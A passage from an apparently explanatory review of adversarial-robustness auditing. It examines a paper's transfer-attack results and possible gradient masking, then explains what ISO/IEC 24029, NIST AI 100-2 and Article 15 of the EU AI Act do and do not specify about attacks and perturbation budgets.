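Their transfer results show a stranger reversal, in which PGD-50 images made on another network, VGG-16, reduced their defence's accuracy to 55.53%, while PGD-50 run directly on the defended network reduced it only to 61.11%. A transfer attack should be weaker, so this could be a sign of gradient masking. But the four other methods in the comparison show the same reversal, so a difference in the set-up is at least as likely. The transfer table gives neither ε nor the dataset, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. A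 report should state the threat model with every table, even when most of the paper uses the same one.

### Official standards and law

No official document relieves the auditor of choosing attacks and budgets. The most relevant international standard is a series from two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, called ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, or ISO/IEC 24029. It has three parts:

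- Part 1, which ISO/IEC (2021) published as a technical report, gives background on existing methods. Its contents include a typical workflow and performance measures for classifiers.
- Part 2, which ISO/IEC (2023) published as a full standard, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness.
- Part 3 does the same for statistical methods. It was still a draft when voting on it closed in April 2026.

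The published scopes of the three parts of ISO/IEC 24029 don't mention any attack, perturbation budget or accuracy curve. The draft of Part 3, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods*, lists three other standards as essential references, but none is an attack suite. They cover AI terminology, a framework for machine-learning systems and the formal methods of Part 2. Readers therefore can't tell from a statement that an audit "follows ISO/IEC 24029" whether the auditor ran PGD-20 once or spent a month on adaptive attacks.

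NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to mitigate them. Talluri calls it authoritative. It gives auditors a shared vocabulary for describing a threat model, but it doesn't set a pass mark or a value of ε.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that technical measures must address where appropriate, but doesn't specify PGD, AutoAttack, a norm or a budget. Talluri cites a legal analysis of how the article's wording relates to machine-learning researchers' use of "robustness", which identified legal difficulties in turning the article into standards.

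Talluri's testing software, AUTO-ART, links its results to the AI Act and to a NIST risk-management framework. These links can help a company organise its evidence, but they reflect Talluri's interpretation of which tests are relevant. A company that offers an audit as evidence under Article 15 still has to explain why its norm and budgets suit the product, and why the measured accuracy is appropriate for how the product is used.
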